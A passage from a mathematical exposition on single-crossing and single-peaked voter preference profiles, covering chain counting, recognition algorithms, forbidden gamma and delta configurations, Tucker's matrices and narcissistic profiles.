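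If two successive rankings in a chain are more than one swap apart, the rankings on a shortest path between them can be inserted. If the last ranking is not the reversal of the first, two neighbouring alternatives in it are still in the first voter's order, and swapping them gives a further ranking to add at the end. A maximal single-crossing collection must therefore contain two rankings that are reversals of each other, as Puppe and Slinko (2018) note in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*. Every single-crossing profile consists of rankings from some maximal chain, possibly repeated.

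For three alternatives there are two maximal chains from a given starting ranking, one for each way round the hexagon to the opposite corner. For four alternatives there are 16, for five 768 and for six 292,864. The general formula, which appears in FindStat's *St001585*, an entry in a database of combinatorial statistics, is

(m(m − 1)/2)! / (1^(m−1) · 3^(m−2) · 5^(m−3) ⋯ (2m − 3)^1).

With m = 4 it gives 720 / (1 · 9 · 5) = 16.

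The formula comes from a result by Richard Stanley (1984). The number of maximal chains equals the number of standard Young tableaux of staircase shape. Such a tableau has rows of m − 1, m − 2, …, 1 cells, filled with the numbers from 1 to m(m − 1)/2 so that they increase along every row and down every column. For m = 3, the staircase has two cells in the top row and one below the left one. The top-left cell must hold 1, and 2 and 3 can go in the other two cells in either order, so there are two fillings.

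According to Ekhad and Zeilberger (2024), in *In how many ways can you play Stanley Solitaire?*, Stanley conjectured the equality from data Paul Edelman sent him. Stanley's proof used symmetric functions. Edelman and Curtis Greene later gave a proof that matches chains with tableaux one to one, as *Enumeration of Standard Young Tableaux* (2014) recounts.

These numbers assume a fixed starting ranking. There are m! possible starting rankings, and each chain can start from either end, so the number of largest single-crossing collections is m!/2 times the number in the formula. That gives 6 for three alternatives (the six halves of the hexagon), 192 for four and 46,080 for five.

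Researchers who need random single-crossing profiles for experiments have to choose among these chains. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method by Szufa and colleagues, which starts with any ranking and repeatedly swaps two randomly chosen neighbours that have not changed places before. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method does not make all chains equally likely. With four alternatives, the chain formed by the seven rankings above has a probability of 1/24, because the method chooses from 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 possible swaps in turn. The chain abcd, bacd, badc, bdac, dbac, dbca, dcba has a probability of 1/12. There are 16 chains, so an even choice would give each a probability of 1/16. This requires choosing each swap with probability proportional to the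 number of chains that continue through it.

### Early direct methods

In 1994, Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne published an algorithm that finds the voter order without the matrix. It inserts the voters into the line while moving others around, and takes O(n² + nm log m) steps. Bredereck and colleagues asked in 2013 for a more direct method than the matrix, although this one was already in print. Doignon and Falmagne wrote in the vocabulary of psychometrics, where researchers were trying to place people and the things they judge on a common scale. Elkind and colleagues suspect that this vocabulary is why economists and computer scientists working on voting did not know of the paper until recently.

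Bredereck and colleagues also had a direct method of their own, inside the proof of another theorem. It keeps the voters in a line of groups and starts with everyone in one group. It then goes through the pairs of alternatives one by one and splits a group whenever its members disagree. For the running example the steps are:

| Pair | Who prefers what | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | V1 prefers a, the others b | V1 / V2, V3, V4 |
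| {b, c} | V1 and V4 prefer c, V2 and V3 prefer b | V1 / V4 / V2, V3 |
| {a, c} | V3 prefers a, the others c | V1 / V4 / V2 / V3 |

In the second step, V4 goes to the left part of its old group because V4 sides with V1. If a pair divides two groups, or if the two sides cannot form the first and last parts of the line, the profile is not single-crossing, and the method can produce a small set of ballots that proves it. The method still checks every voter's opinion on every pair, so it takes O(nm²) steps, as many as the matrix test.

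The voter order can be found from distances between voters instead of the matrix. In 2012, Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko proposed an algorithm similar to one that guesses the leftmost voter, sorts the others by distance from that voter, and tests whether the resulting order is single-crossing. If the guess is right, the sorted order is correct, because distances from an end voter never decrease along the line. The drawback is that the algorithm may have to try all n voters as the leftmost, which takes O(n²m log m) steps if all rankings differ.

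Elkind and colleagues removed the guessing in 2022. Their algorithm picks two reference voters with different rankings and determines whether each other voter is to the left of both, between them or to the right of both. It does this by comparing the three distances among them, the largest of which is between the outer two. Each voter's score is their distance from the first reference voter, with a minus sign if they are to the left of that reference voter.

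The reference voters are V4, with score 0, and V2, with score 1, and the distance between them is 1. V1 is at distance 1 from V4 and 2 from V2. The largest of these three distances is between V1 and V2, so V4 is in the middle and V1 gets −1. V3 is at distance 2 from V4 and 1 from V2, so V2 is in the middle and V3 gets 2. Sorting by score gives V1, V4, V2, V3. If the largest distance is not the sum of the other two, no voter is in the middle, and the algorithm rejects the profile immediately.

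### Start from the furthest voter

Baharav and colleagues simplified this further in 2025 with the observation that a voter at an end of the line is easy to find. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Take any voter p and compute everyone's distance from p.
2. Let x be a voter at the greatest distance.
3. Sort all the voters by distance from x, with ties in any order.
4. Check that the distances add up along this order. If they do, return it. Otherwise report that the profile is not single-crossing.

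With V1 as p in the running example, V2 is at distance 2, V3 at distance 3 and V4 at distance 1, so x is V3. The distances from V3 are 1 to V2, 2 to V4 and 3 to V1, which gives the order V3, V2, V4, V1. The steps between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals d(V3, V1), so the order passes. It is the reverse of the order the matrix test found.

V1 is at an end of the line, but any starting voter works. If we start from V2, the furthest voter is V1, at distance 2, and sorting by distance from V1 gives V1, V4, V2, V3.

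*Proof of correctness.* The check in step 4 accepts only single-crossing orders, so the algorithm never accepts a profile that it should reject. It remains to show that it accepts every single-crossing profile. Take such a profile and a single-crossing order of it. If all rankings are the same, every order passes. Otherwise x differs from p, and we may assume that x stands to the right of p, because reversing the line changes nothing. Let z be the last voter on the right. Distances add up along the line, so

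d(p, z) = d(p, x) + d(x, z).

No voter is further from p than x is, so d(x, z) must be 0. This means that x has the same ranking as z, and distances from x are the same as distances from z. Now compare two other voters, of whom v stands closer to z than w does. By additivity d(z, w) = d(z, v) + d(v, w), so w is further from z than v is, unless v and w have the same ranking. Sorting by distance from x therefore lists the voters from right to left, except that voters with identical rankings may trade places. Such trades do not affect the check, so the order passes. ∎

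The proof also shows one way a profile can fail to be single-crossing. Suppose V1 votes acb instead of cab, the change that made the matrix test fail. V1's distances are then 3 to V2 and 2 to both V3 and V4, so x is V2. V3 and V4 are both at distance 1 from V2 but have different rankings. In a single-crossing profile, two different rankings can't be at the same distance from an end, so this profile isn't single-crossing. The check fails whichever of the two comes first, because V3 and V4 are at distance 2 from each other and the two steps therefore add up to 3 instead of 1. With Condorcet's rankings, every two voters are at distance 2, so no voter can be between the other two.

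### How fast the direct methods are

The running time depends mostly on how quickly a program can compute one swap distance. Comparing the two rankings pair by pair takes about m²/2 steps, and sorting is faster. To compare cab with bca, number the alternatives by their places in cab, so that c is 1, a is 2 and b is 3. The ranking bca then reads 3, 1, 2, and the distance is the number of pairs in this list that are out of order, which is 2. Merge sort can count these pairs while it sorts the list, in O(m log m) steps. In 2010, Timothy Chan and Mihai Pătraşcu found a way to count them in O(m√(log m)) steps.

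The algorithm by Baharav and colleagues computes about 3n distances: n from p, n from x and n between neighbours in the final check. Sorting the voters is cheap, since the distances are whole numbers no greater than m(m − 1)/2. The total is O(nm√log m). The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Matrix and PQ-tree (Bredereck and colleagues) | O(nm²) |
| Splitting groups (Bredereck and colleagues) | O(nm²) |
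| Guessing the left end, for distinct rankings | O(n²m log m) |
| Doignon and Falmagne | O(n² + nm log m) |
| Two reference voters (Elkind and colleagues) | O(nm log m) |
| Furthest voter (Baharav and colleagues) | O(nm√log m) |

The last improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. Baharav and colleagues remark that the method with two reference voters reaches the same bound if it uses Chan and Pătraşcu's routine and a suitable way of sorting the scores. With 100 alternatives, √log m is about 2.6, and the notation omits constants that could easily outweigh a factor that small. The main advantage of the 2025 algorithm is that it is simple enough to explain in four steps.

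Even compared with the matrix, the direct methods save little when there are few alternatives. With 1,000 voters and 10 alternatives, the matrix has 45,000 ones, while computing 3,000 distances by merge sort takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. With 100 alternatives, there are about 5 million ones and 2 million comparisons, and with 1,000 alternatives, about 500 million and 30 million. Most elections have few candidates, and in those the better reason to use distances is reliability. PQ-tree programs often contain errors, while this algorithm only has to count disagreements and sort numbers. In a small election, it can even count the disagreements pair by pair.

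The ballots have nm entries, so any method that reads all of them takes at least nm steps. Methods with O(nm) steps exist for single-peaked profiles, but Elkind and colleagues listed finding one for single-crossing profiles as an open problem in 2022, and none seems to have appeared since.

For elections with many voters, however, the limit on different rankings already gives a linear-time method. A program can sort the ballots in dictionary order and merge identical ones in O(nm + m²) steps. If more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings remain, the profile is not single-crossing. Otherwise the furthest-voter algorithm runs on at most that many rankings, which takes O(m³√log m) steps regardless of the number of voters. When n is at least m²√log m, the total is therefore O(nm). The argument does not give linear time when there are many alternatives and few voters, as when a handful of judges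 rank hundreds of entries.

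## What proves that a profile is not single-crossing?

A suitable voter order proves that a profile is single-crossing, but proving that it is not requires ruling out all n! orders of the n voters. Bredereck and colleagues showed that a short proof always exists, because every profile that is not single-crossing contains three or four voters whose preferences on a few pairs of alternatives rule out every order. Such a pattern is called a forbidden configuration, and they named the two kinds gamma and delta.

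### The two configurations

A gamma configuration consists of three voters and three pairs of alternatives, such that each voter stands alone against the other two on one of the pairs. The table shows which alternative each voter prefers:

| | {a, b} | {c, d} | {e, f} |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | **b** | c | e |
| Y | a | **d** | e |
| Z | a | c | **f** |

X cannot stand between Y and Z, because support would switch from a to b and back. For the same reason, Y cannot be in the middle because of {c, d}, and Z cannot because of {e, f}. One of the three voters must be in the middle, so no order of X, Y and Z is single-crossing. Any larger profile that contains them also fails to be single-crossing, because deleting voters preserves the property.

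A delta configuration consists of four voters who show all four combinations of opinion on two pairs:

| | {a, b} | {c, d} |
|---|---|---|
| W | a | c |
| X | a | d |
| Y | b | c |
| Z | b | d |

In this profile, no voter can come first in a single-crossing order. If W came first, X would have to come second, because X is the only other voter who prefers a to b. But Y would also have to come second, because Y is the only other voter who prefers c to d. The same argument rules out each of the other voters, since each agrees with one voter on {a, b} and a different one on {c, d}.

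The letters in these tables need not stand for different alternatives. Condorcet's rankings abc, bca and cab use only three alternatives and form a gamma configuration on the pairs {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. The rankings bcda, dcba and cbad form one with four alternatives, where the first voter is alone on {b, c}, the second on {b, d} and the third on {a, d}. Their majority relation is cbda, so a gamma configuration can occur without a Condorcet cycle.

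The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc form a delta configuration, a pattern that is likely when voters judge two unrelated questions. Suppose residents rank two designs for a park and two for a library. If their taste in parks has little to do with their taste in libraries, all four combinations of preferences will soon appear. Four residents, one with each combination, are then enough to show that no ordering of the whole town is single-crossing.

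The two kinds of configuration differ in their swap distances. In a gamma configuration, no voter lies between the other two, so none of the three distances is the sum of the other two. The rankings abcd, abdc, badc and bacd, an example of the other kind, form a square. Neighbouring corners are one swap apart and opposite corners are two swaps apart, so any three of the rankings can be placed on a line with these distances, but all four cannot.

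With three alternatives, a delta configuration consists of four rankings such as abc, acb, cba and bca. These are the ends of two opposite sides of the hexagon of rankings. Up to renaming the alternatives, this profile and Condorcet's three rankings are the only profiles with three alternatives that are not single-crossing but become so when any voter is removed. For any number of alternatives, Elkind and colleagues count 30 forbidden profiles, up to renaming the alternatives and reordering the voters.

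### Why there are no other obstructions

**Theorem (Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger).** A profile is single-crossing if and only if it contains neither a gamma configuration nor a delta configuration.

It remains to show that a profile with neither configuration has a single-crossing order. The proof builds one with the method that splits a line of voters into blocks, pair by pair. After each round, two things are true:

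1. Every boundary between neighbouring blocks is the cut point of some pair already handled. Everyone to the left of the boundary prefers one alternative of that pair, and everyone to the right prefers the other.
2. Every pair already handled has its cut point at a boundary, unless all voters agree on it.

Now let {a, b} be the next pair, and call a block mixed if it contains supporters of both alternatives.

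If there are at least two blocks, the first and the last cannot both be mixed. If both were mixed, each would contain a supporter of a and a supporter of b. By the first property, some earlier pair {x, y} separates the two blocks, so these four voters would show all four combinations of opinion on {a, b} and {x, y}. They would then form a delta, but the profile contains no delta.

If a profile contains no gamma configuration, then for any three voters from three different blocks on the line, the left and right voters cannot agree on a pair {a, b} while the middle voter disagrees. Otherwise the middle voter would be alone on {a, b}. The left voter is alone on the pair of a boundary that separates that voter from the other two, and the right voter is alone on the pair of another boundary, so the three would form a gamma configuration.

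To place the cut when there is only one block, we split it into the supporters of a and the supporters of b. If there are more blocks, suppose that the first is not mixed and that everyone in it prefers a. If no block contains a supporter of b, the voters are unanimous and nothing needs to change. Otherwise, take the first block that contains one. Everyone before this block prefers a, and everyone after it prefers b, since a later supporter of a would complete the pattern a, b, a. If the block itself is mixed, we split it and put the supporters of a on the left. If instead the first block of the line is mixed, the last one is not, and the same argument works from the other end.

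Both properties still hold after the split. Once every pair has had its turn, all the cut points are at boundaries, so listing the voters block by block gives a single-crossing order. ∎

When the method fails, it can identify the voters responsible if it records which pair created each boundary. In the running example, if V1 votes acb instead of cab while V2, V3 and V4 still vote bca, bac and cba, the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} produce the line V1 / V4 / V2, V3. On {a, c}, V1 prefers a, V4 prefers c and V3 prefers a, which is the forbidden pattern. The pair {a, b} created the boundary after V1, and {b, c} created the boundary before V3. Among these three voters, V1 is alone on {a, b}, V3 on {b, c} and V4 on {a, c}, so none of them can stand between the other two. The ballots acb, bac and cba therefore prove that none of the 24 orders works, and checking this takes nine comparisons.

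The theorem also means that a profile is single-crossing if and only if every four of its voters form a single-crossing profile. This gives a crude test that checks every group of four voters. A profile with 100 voters has 3,921,225 such groups.

### When the delta configuration matters

A profile that fails to be single-crossing only because of a delta configuration contains exactly four different rankings. Any profile with five or more different rankings that is not single-crossing therefore contains a gamma configuration.

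*Proof.* Suppose a profile contains the voters W, X, Y and Z from the delta table and a voter V whose ranking differs from each of theirs. V agrees with one of the four, say W, on both {a, b} and {c, d}. Since the rankings of V and W differ, there is a pair {e, f} on which W prefers e to f and V prefers f to e.

Suppose there were no gamma configuration. Among W, X and Y, X is alone on {c, d} and Y is alone on {a, b}, so W cannot be alone on {e, f}. X or Y must therefore join W in preferring e to f. The same argument with V in place of W shows that X or Y must prefer f to e, so X and Y disagree on {e, f}. Assume that X prefers e and Y prefers f. The other case is the same with the two pairs of the table exchanged.

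If Z prefers f, then X is alone on {e, f} among V, X and Z, while V is alone on {c, d} and Z on {a, b}. If Z prefers e, then Y is alone on {e, f} among W, Y and Z, while W is alone on {a, b} and Z on {c, d}. Either way there is a gamma configuration, which is a contradiction. ∎

This explains why Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found that every election in their data without a gamma configuration also had no delta configuration.

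### Why the configurations cannot be smaller

Condorcet's example needs only three alternatives, so six may seem wasteful. Bredereck and colleagues show with this profile that some failures involve all six:

- X: bacdef
- Y: abdcef
- Z: abcdfe

Each ranking is one swap away from abcdef, so the voters disagree only on {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. Each voter is alone on one of these pairs and so cannot stand in the middle, which means the profile is not single-crossing. Deleting any alternative removes one of the pairs, and the voter who was alone on it can then stand in the middle, making the profile single-crossing. Deleting a voter also makes it single-crossing, because any two voters are. Since every smaller profile inside this one is single-crossing, any list of forbidden patterns needs an entry with at least three voters and six alternatives.

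The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc play the same role for the delta configuration. If any one alternative is removed, the voters disagree on only one pair. If one voter is removed, say badc, the remaining three are single-crossing with abcd between the other two. So the list also needs an entry with at least four voters and four alternatives. Neither configuration can replace the other, because the profile with six alternatives has too few voters to contain a delta, and any three of these four voters are single-crossing.

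Not every restriction has a finite list of this kind. In *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015) study profiles in which voters and alternatives have positions on a line and each voter prefers whatever is nearer. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a profile with 2k voters and 4k alternatives for which no such positions exist, although removing any one voter makes them possible. Since these profiles grow without limit, no finite list can describe the restriction. They point out that a finite list, such as the one for single-crossing profiles, gives a polynomial-time test, because a program can look for each entry in turn.

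### Tucker's infinite list

A profile fails the matrix test when its voter-by-pair matrix lacks the consecutive ones property. Alan Tucker's *A structure theorem for the consecutive 1's property* (1972) lists the minimal 0-1 matrices that lack this property. The list consists of three infinite families and two single matrices. The two single matrices have four columns each, and one has five rows and the other six. A 0-1 matrix has the property if and only if it contains none of Tucker's matrices, where "contains" allows deleting and reordering rows and columns.

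The simplest family consists of circles. Arrange k rows in a circle, with k at least 3, and add a column for every two neighbours, with ones in just those two rows. For k = 4 this gives:

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| row 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column requires its two rows to be adjacent, so the circle needs k adjacent pairs, but k rows in a line have only k − 1. Deleting any row or column breaks the circle, and the rest can then be arranged in a line. Every circle, whatever its size, is therefore a minimal failure. In the other two families, a chain of overlapping columns fixes the order of some rows, and one or two longer columns then require another row to be where it cannot fit.

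A voter-by-pair matrix avoids this variety because it contains each pair in both directions, so every column comes with its negation. In a gamma configuration, the columns in which the lone voter has the 0 form the circle of three. In a delta configuration, the two pairs give four columns, with ones at W and X, at Y and Z, at W and Y, and at X and Z. These form the circle of four, with the voters in the order W, X, Z, Y.

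Circles of five or more rows add nothing new, because a matrix with such a circle also contains a delta configuration. In the column for rows 1 and 2 and the column for rows 2 and 3, rows 1 to 4 have the entries 10, 11, 01 and 00, which are all four combinations. With the negated columns included, these four rows form a circle of four.

Terzopoulou, Karpov and Obraztsova (2021), in *Restricted Domains of Dichotomous Preferences with Possibly Incomplete Information*, found two columns of this kind in all of Tucker's matrices except the circle of three. They were studying approval ballots, on which voters only approve or disapprove of each alternative, and wanted the approvers of each alternative to stand together at one end of the line. Their observation gives a second proof of the theorem on single-crossing profiles. If a profile is not single-crossing, its matrix contains one of Tucker's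 matrices. If that matrix is the circle of three, the profile has a gamma configuration. Otherwise, it has a delta configuration.

The negated columns help only because the voters are ordered in a line. On a circle, a column's ones are consecutive exactly when its zeros are, so negating a column changes nothing. Safe determined the minimal failures for circular orders in *Characterization and linear-time detection of minimal obstructions to concave-round graphs* (2016). That list is also infinite, and the number of its matrices with k columns grows exponentially with k.

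Ties have a similar effect. In *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) ask whether a set of approval ballots could have come from voters with single-crossing rankings. A voter who approves of both a and b reveals no preference between them, so a 0 under (a, b) no longer implies a 1 under (b, a). Circles of every size are then separate obstructions again. Suppose n alternatives, with n at least 4, are arranged in a circle, and each of n voters approves of a different pair of neighbours. No single-crossing profile could have produced these ballots, but one could have if any one voter or alternative were missing.

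### Finding a configuration quickly

The fastest tests reject a profile without identifying which part of it prevents single-crossing. Lindzey and McConnell (2014), in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Finding Tucker Submatrices and Lekkerkerker-Boland Subgraphs*, describe an algorithm that finds one of Tucker's matrices in any matrix without the consecutive ones property, in time proportional to the size of the matrix. For a profile this takes O(nm²) steps, and two or three columns of the Tucker matrix then give a delta or a gamma configuration. The splitting method also finds such a configuration in O(nm²) steps.

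Baharav and colleagues give a faster method that can use any test as a black box. In its simplest form, it removes each voter and then each alternative in turn, rerunning the test after each removal. If the remaining profile still fails, the removal is permanent; otherwise, the method puts the voter or alternative back.

In the earlier profile with ballots V1 = acb, V2 = bca, V3 = bac and V4 = cba, removing V1 leaves a single-crossing profile, so V1 stays. Removing V2 leaves a profile that is still not single-crossing, so V2 is left out. Removing V3 or V4 as well would leave two voters, and removing an alternative would leave two alternatives. Either result would be single-crossing, so the remaining voters and all the alternatives stay. This leaves acb, bac and cba, the same three ballots that the splitting method found.

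The procedure ends with a profile that fails the test but would pass if any voter or alternative were removed. By the theorem, such a profile consists of a single forbidden configuration, with at most four voters and six alternatives. However, the procedure takes n + m tests, or 1,010 for 1,000 voters and 10 alternatives.

Removing whole groups avoids this. The algorithm divides the voters into seven groups of roughly equal size. A forbidden configuration involves at most four voters, so at least three groups contain none of them, and removing any one of those groups leaves a profile that is still not single-crossing. Finding such a group takes at most seven tests, and discarding it leaves about six sevenths of the voters. The algorithm repeats this until fewer than seven voters are left, then does the same with the alternatives. It uses seven groups because a configuration can involve six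 alternatives, so seven are needed to guarantee that at least one group contains none of them.

The total cost stays low because each round works on a smaller profile. If one test on the full profile takes time T, and the time is proportional to the number of voters, the rounds that remove voters take at most about

7T · (1 + 6/7 + (6/7)² + ⋯) = 7T · 7 = 49T.

When there were many voters, the rounds that remove alternatives take comparatively little time, since at most six voters are left. In any case, the same series bounds the time they take. The whole search therefore takes at most a constant number of times as long as one test, and it takes O(nm√log m) steps with the furthest-voter algorithm. The constant is easy to lower. Using five groups for the voters is enough and reduces 49 to 25.

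The search also protects against faulty software. If a program wrongly rejects a profile, the search cannot end with a gamma or delta configuration, because the profile contains none. The search may get stuck because the program accepts the profile whichever group is removed, which never happens when the program is correct and the profile is not single-crossing. Otherwise the search ends with a few voters and alternatives, and a person can compare their ballots and see that they form neither configuration.

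## How is single-crossing related to single-peakedness?

Single-crossing requires an ordering of the voters, while single-peakedness requires an ordering of the alternatives, called the axis. Neither property implies the other, but a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked if every alternative is some voter's first choice. The consecutive ones test can check for both properties, using a different matrix for each.

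### Single-peaked profiles

A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be put in an order, called the axis, in which every voter's k best alternatives form an interval for every k from 1 to m. Suppose the axis consists of tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. A voter whose favourite is 20 percent must have 10 or 30 percent as second choice. If it is 30, the third choice must be 10 or 40.

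This agrees with Black's description, in which a voter likes alternatives less the further they lie to either side of the favourite. Each time k increases by one, the interval gains one alternative at its left or right end, so the alternatives on each side enter in order of nearness to the favourite.

The condition can also be stated for three alternatives at a time. If a, b and c stand in this order on the axis, no voter may prefer both a and c to b. Elkind and colleagues call this pattern a valley, because a curve of the voter's preferences would dip at b. If a voter has a valley at b, some set of the voter's best alternatives contains a and c but not b, so it is not an interval. Conversely, if a set of the voter's best alternatives is not an interval, it leaves out an alternative between two of its members, and the voter has a valley there.

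In a single-peaked profile, an alternative that some voter ranks last must be at an end of the axis, since it would otherwise lie between two alternatives that the voter prefers to it. The axis has only two ends, so voters can rank at most two different alternatives last.

### The matrix test for an axis

Bartholdi and Trick published their test in a 1986 paper on pairing roommates. According to *Roommates with Convex Preferences* (2025), they showed that a stable pairing exists if people can be lined up by type and prefer roommates similar to themselves. A pairing is stable if no two people would rather live with each other than with their own roommates.

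Their matrix, arranged like the one in the test for voters, has a row for each alternative and a column for each pair of a voter and a number k. The entry is 1 if the alternative is among the voter's k best. The ones in a column are consecutive exactly when these k alternatives form an interval, so the row orders that make the ones consecutive in every column are exactly the axes. The columns for k = 1 and k = m have consecutive ones in every order, which leaves n(m − 2) columns to check.

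For example, take the profile with the rankings bcda, dcba and cbad, which Bredereck and colleagues attribute to Saporiti and Tohmé:

| | bcda, k = 2 | bcda, k = 3 | dcba, k = 2 | dcba, k = 3 | cbad, k = 2 | cbad, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ones are consecutive in every column, so abcd is an axis. The only other axis is its reversal, as a PQ-tree shows. Requiring {b, c} to be consecutive gives the tree (a (b c) d), which allows 12 orders. Adding {c, d} reduces this to (a [b c d]), which allows 4, and adding {a, b, c} leaves only [a b c d].

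The running example, with the rankings cab, bca, bac and cba, fails the test. The two best alternatives are a and c for the first voter, b and c for the second, and a and b for the third. Each pair of alternatives would therefore have to be neighbours, which is impossible for three alternatives on a line. The columns for these three sets form Tucker's circle of three, which also appears in the voter-by-pair matrix of Condorcet's rankings.

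The two tests compare as follows:

| | Single-crossing | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | voters | alternatives |
| Columns | ordered pairs of alternatives | a voter and a number k |
| Ones in a column | the voters who prefer a to b | the voter's k best alternatives |
| Columns that matter | m(m − 1) | n(m − 2) |
| A good row order | a voter order | an axis |
| Steps with a PQ-tree | O(nm²) | O(nm²) |

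Another difference is that the voter-by-pair matrix contains the negation of each of its columns, while the matrix for single-peakedness does not. Single-peakedness allows a voter's worst alternatives to lie at both ends of the axis. Adding the negations would force them to form an interval too, and with three or more alternatives, the only rankings that fit an axis would then be the axis itself and its reversal.

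Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk (2008), in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, improved on Bartholdi and Trick's running time by building the axis from the outside inwards. In the profile above, the last-ranked alternatives are a and d, so they go to the ends, leaving b and c for the middle. The voter with dcba prefers both c and d to b, so b cannot stand between c and d and must go next to a. In each round, the method examines only the lowest remaining alternative on each ballot and makes a few comparisons, so it takes O(nm) steps in total.

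### Why neither property implies the other

The running example is single-crossing but not single-peaked. Its voters rank three different alternatives last (b, a, c and a, respectively), but in a single-peaked profile only the two alternatives at the ends of the axis can be ranked last.

A single-crossing profile stays single-crossing when every ballot is reversed, because this only swaps the columns (a, b) and (b, a) of the voter-by-pair matrix. But reversal can create or destroy single-peakedness. Reversing the running example gives the rankings bac, acb, cab and abc, which are single-peaked with axis bac because nobody ranks a last any more. Elkind and colleagues call a profile single-caved if reversing its ballots makes it single-peaked. Such preferences can arise when people vote on where to put a polluting factory and everyone wants it as far away as possible.

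Conversely, the profile bcda, dcba, cbad is single-peaked but not single-crossing, because it contains a gamma configuration.

A single-peaked profile that is not single-crossing needs at least four alternatives. With three alternatives and the axis abc, the single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. These are four successive corners of the hexagon of rankings, so every profile on them is single-crossing. The hexagon has six such sets of four successive corners. Three of them are single-peaked, one for each choice of the middle alternative. Reversing every ranking in these gives the other three, one of which is the running example.

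Conversely, a single-crossing profile need not be single-peaked, even with only two voters. Every two-voter profile is single-crossing, but the rankings dabc and dcba are not single-peaked on any axis. Among a, b and c, the first voter ranks c last and the second ranks a last, so b must lie between a and c. If d is on a's side of b, the second voter prefers both c and d to b, which creates a valley at b. If d is on c's side, the first voter prefers both a and d to b, which again creates a valley.

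This pattern is one of two forbidden configurations for single-peakedness, which Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer identified in 2011. In it, two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders and both prefer some fourth alternative to the middle one. In the other, three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives last. A profile that contains neither configuration is single-peaked, just as a profile that contains none of the forbidden configurations for single-crossing is single-crossing. Condorcet's three rankings are not single-peaked, because each voter ranks a different alternative last, and not single-crossing, because the three voters form a gamma configuration.

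### When every alternative is someone's first choice

A profile is narcissistic if every alternative is the first choice of at least one voter. The name comes from settings such as the roommate problem, where the voters are also the alternatives and each ranks themselves first. Some authors use the more neutral term "minimally rich".

**Theorem.** A narcissistic single-crossing profile is single-peaked, and the first voter's ranking is an axis.

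*Proof.* Suppose some voter V has a valley on this axis. Then there are alternatives a, b and c, in this order in the first voter's ranking, such that V prefers both a and c to b. Since the profile is narcissistic, some voter T ranks b first.

- On {a, b}, the first voter and V prefer a, and T prefers b. T therefore cannot stand between them and must come after V.
- On {b, c}, the first voter and T prefer b, and V prefers c. V therefore cannot stand between them, so T must come before V.

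These two conclusions contradict each other, so no voter has a valley. ∎

Chen and Finnendahl (2017), in *On the Number of Single-Peaked Narcissistic or Single-Crossing Narcissistic Preference Profiles*, credit this result to Saporiti and Tohmé. *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (2019) extends it to rankings with ties. The running example violates the assumption because nobody ranks *a* first.

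Chen and Finnendahl give a narcissistic profile with the rankings abcd, bcda, cbda and dcba. It is single-crossing in this order and single-peaked with axis abcd. The converse of the theorem is false even for narcissistic profiles. If the third voter swaps the last two alternatives and votes cbad, the profile is still narcissistic and single-peaked. But the four voters now prefer a, d, a and d on {a, d}, so the profile is not single-crossing in this order. No other order works either, because the last three rankings form Saporiti and Tohmé's profile, which is not single-crossing.

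Chen and Finnendahl also counted how many single-peaked profiles are single-crossing when there are as many voters as alternatives and each voter has a different first choice. For a fixed axis, the number of single-peaked profiles is the product of the binomial coefficients C(m − 1, i) for i from 1 to m − 2. Of these, 2^((m−1)(m−2)/2) are single-crossing for the corresponding fixed voter order. With four alternatives the counts are 9 and 8, so the profile above is the only exception. With five they are 96 and 64, and with ten they are about 11.8 trillion and 69 billion, so about one in 170 of the single-peaked profiles is single-crossing.

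#### Profiles with both properties

Every narcissistic single-crossing profile is also single-peaked, and deleting voters preserves both properties. Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron proved the converse in *A Characterization of the Single-Peaked Single-Crossing Domain*: every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing can be obtained from a narcissistic single-crossing profile by deleting zero or more voters.

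To see why, take a profile with both properties and add voters until every alternative is somebody's first choice.

1. Choose an axis that still gives a single-crossing profile when a new voter with the axis as their ranking joins the front of the line. Such an axis always exists, though proving this is the difficult part.
2. Add a voter with the reversed axis at the other end. This always works, because any pair that has not switched yet can switch there.
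3. The voters' first choices now move along the axis from its left end to its right end without turning back. If two neighbouring voters v and w skip some alternatives, let t be the next alternative to the right of v's favourite. Move t to the top of v's ranking, and insert a voter with the resulting ranking between v and w. Repeat until no alternative is missing.

The third step keeps the profile single-crossing. Since v's favourite lies to the left of t, v prefers t to everything further right. Likewise, w's favourite lies to the right of t, so w prefers t to everything further left. Therefore no alternative is better than t for both v and w, so the new ranking lies between theirs. It is also single-peaked, so the step can continue from there.

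For example, the profile consisting of bcda followed by dcba is single-crossing, and it is single-peaked with respect to the axis abcd. It stays single-crossing when abcd is added at the front, and it already ends with the reversed axis, dcba. Every alternative except c is now the first choice in some ranking. Moving c to the top of bcda gives cbda, and inserting this ranking between bcda and dcba completes Chen and Finnendahl's example.

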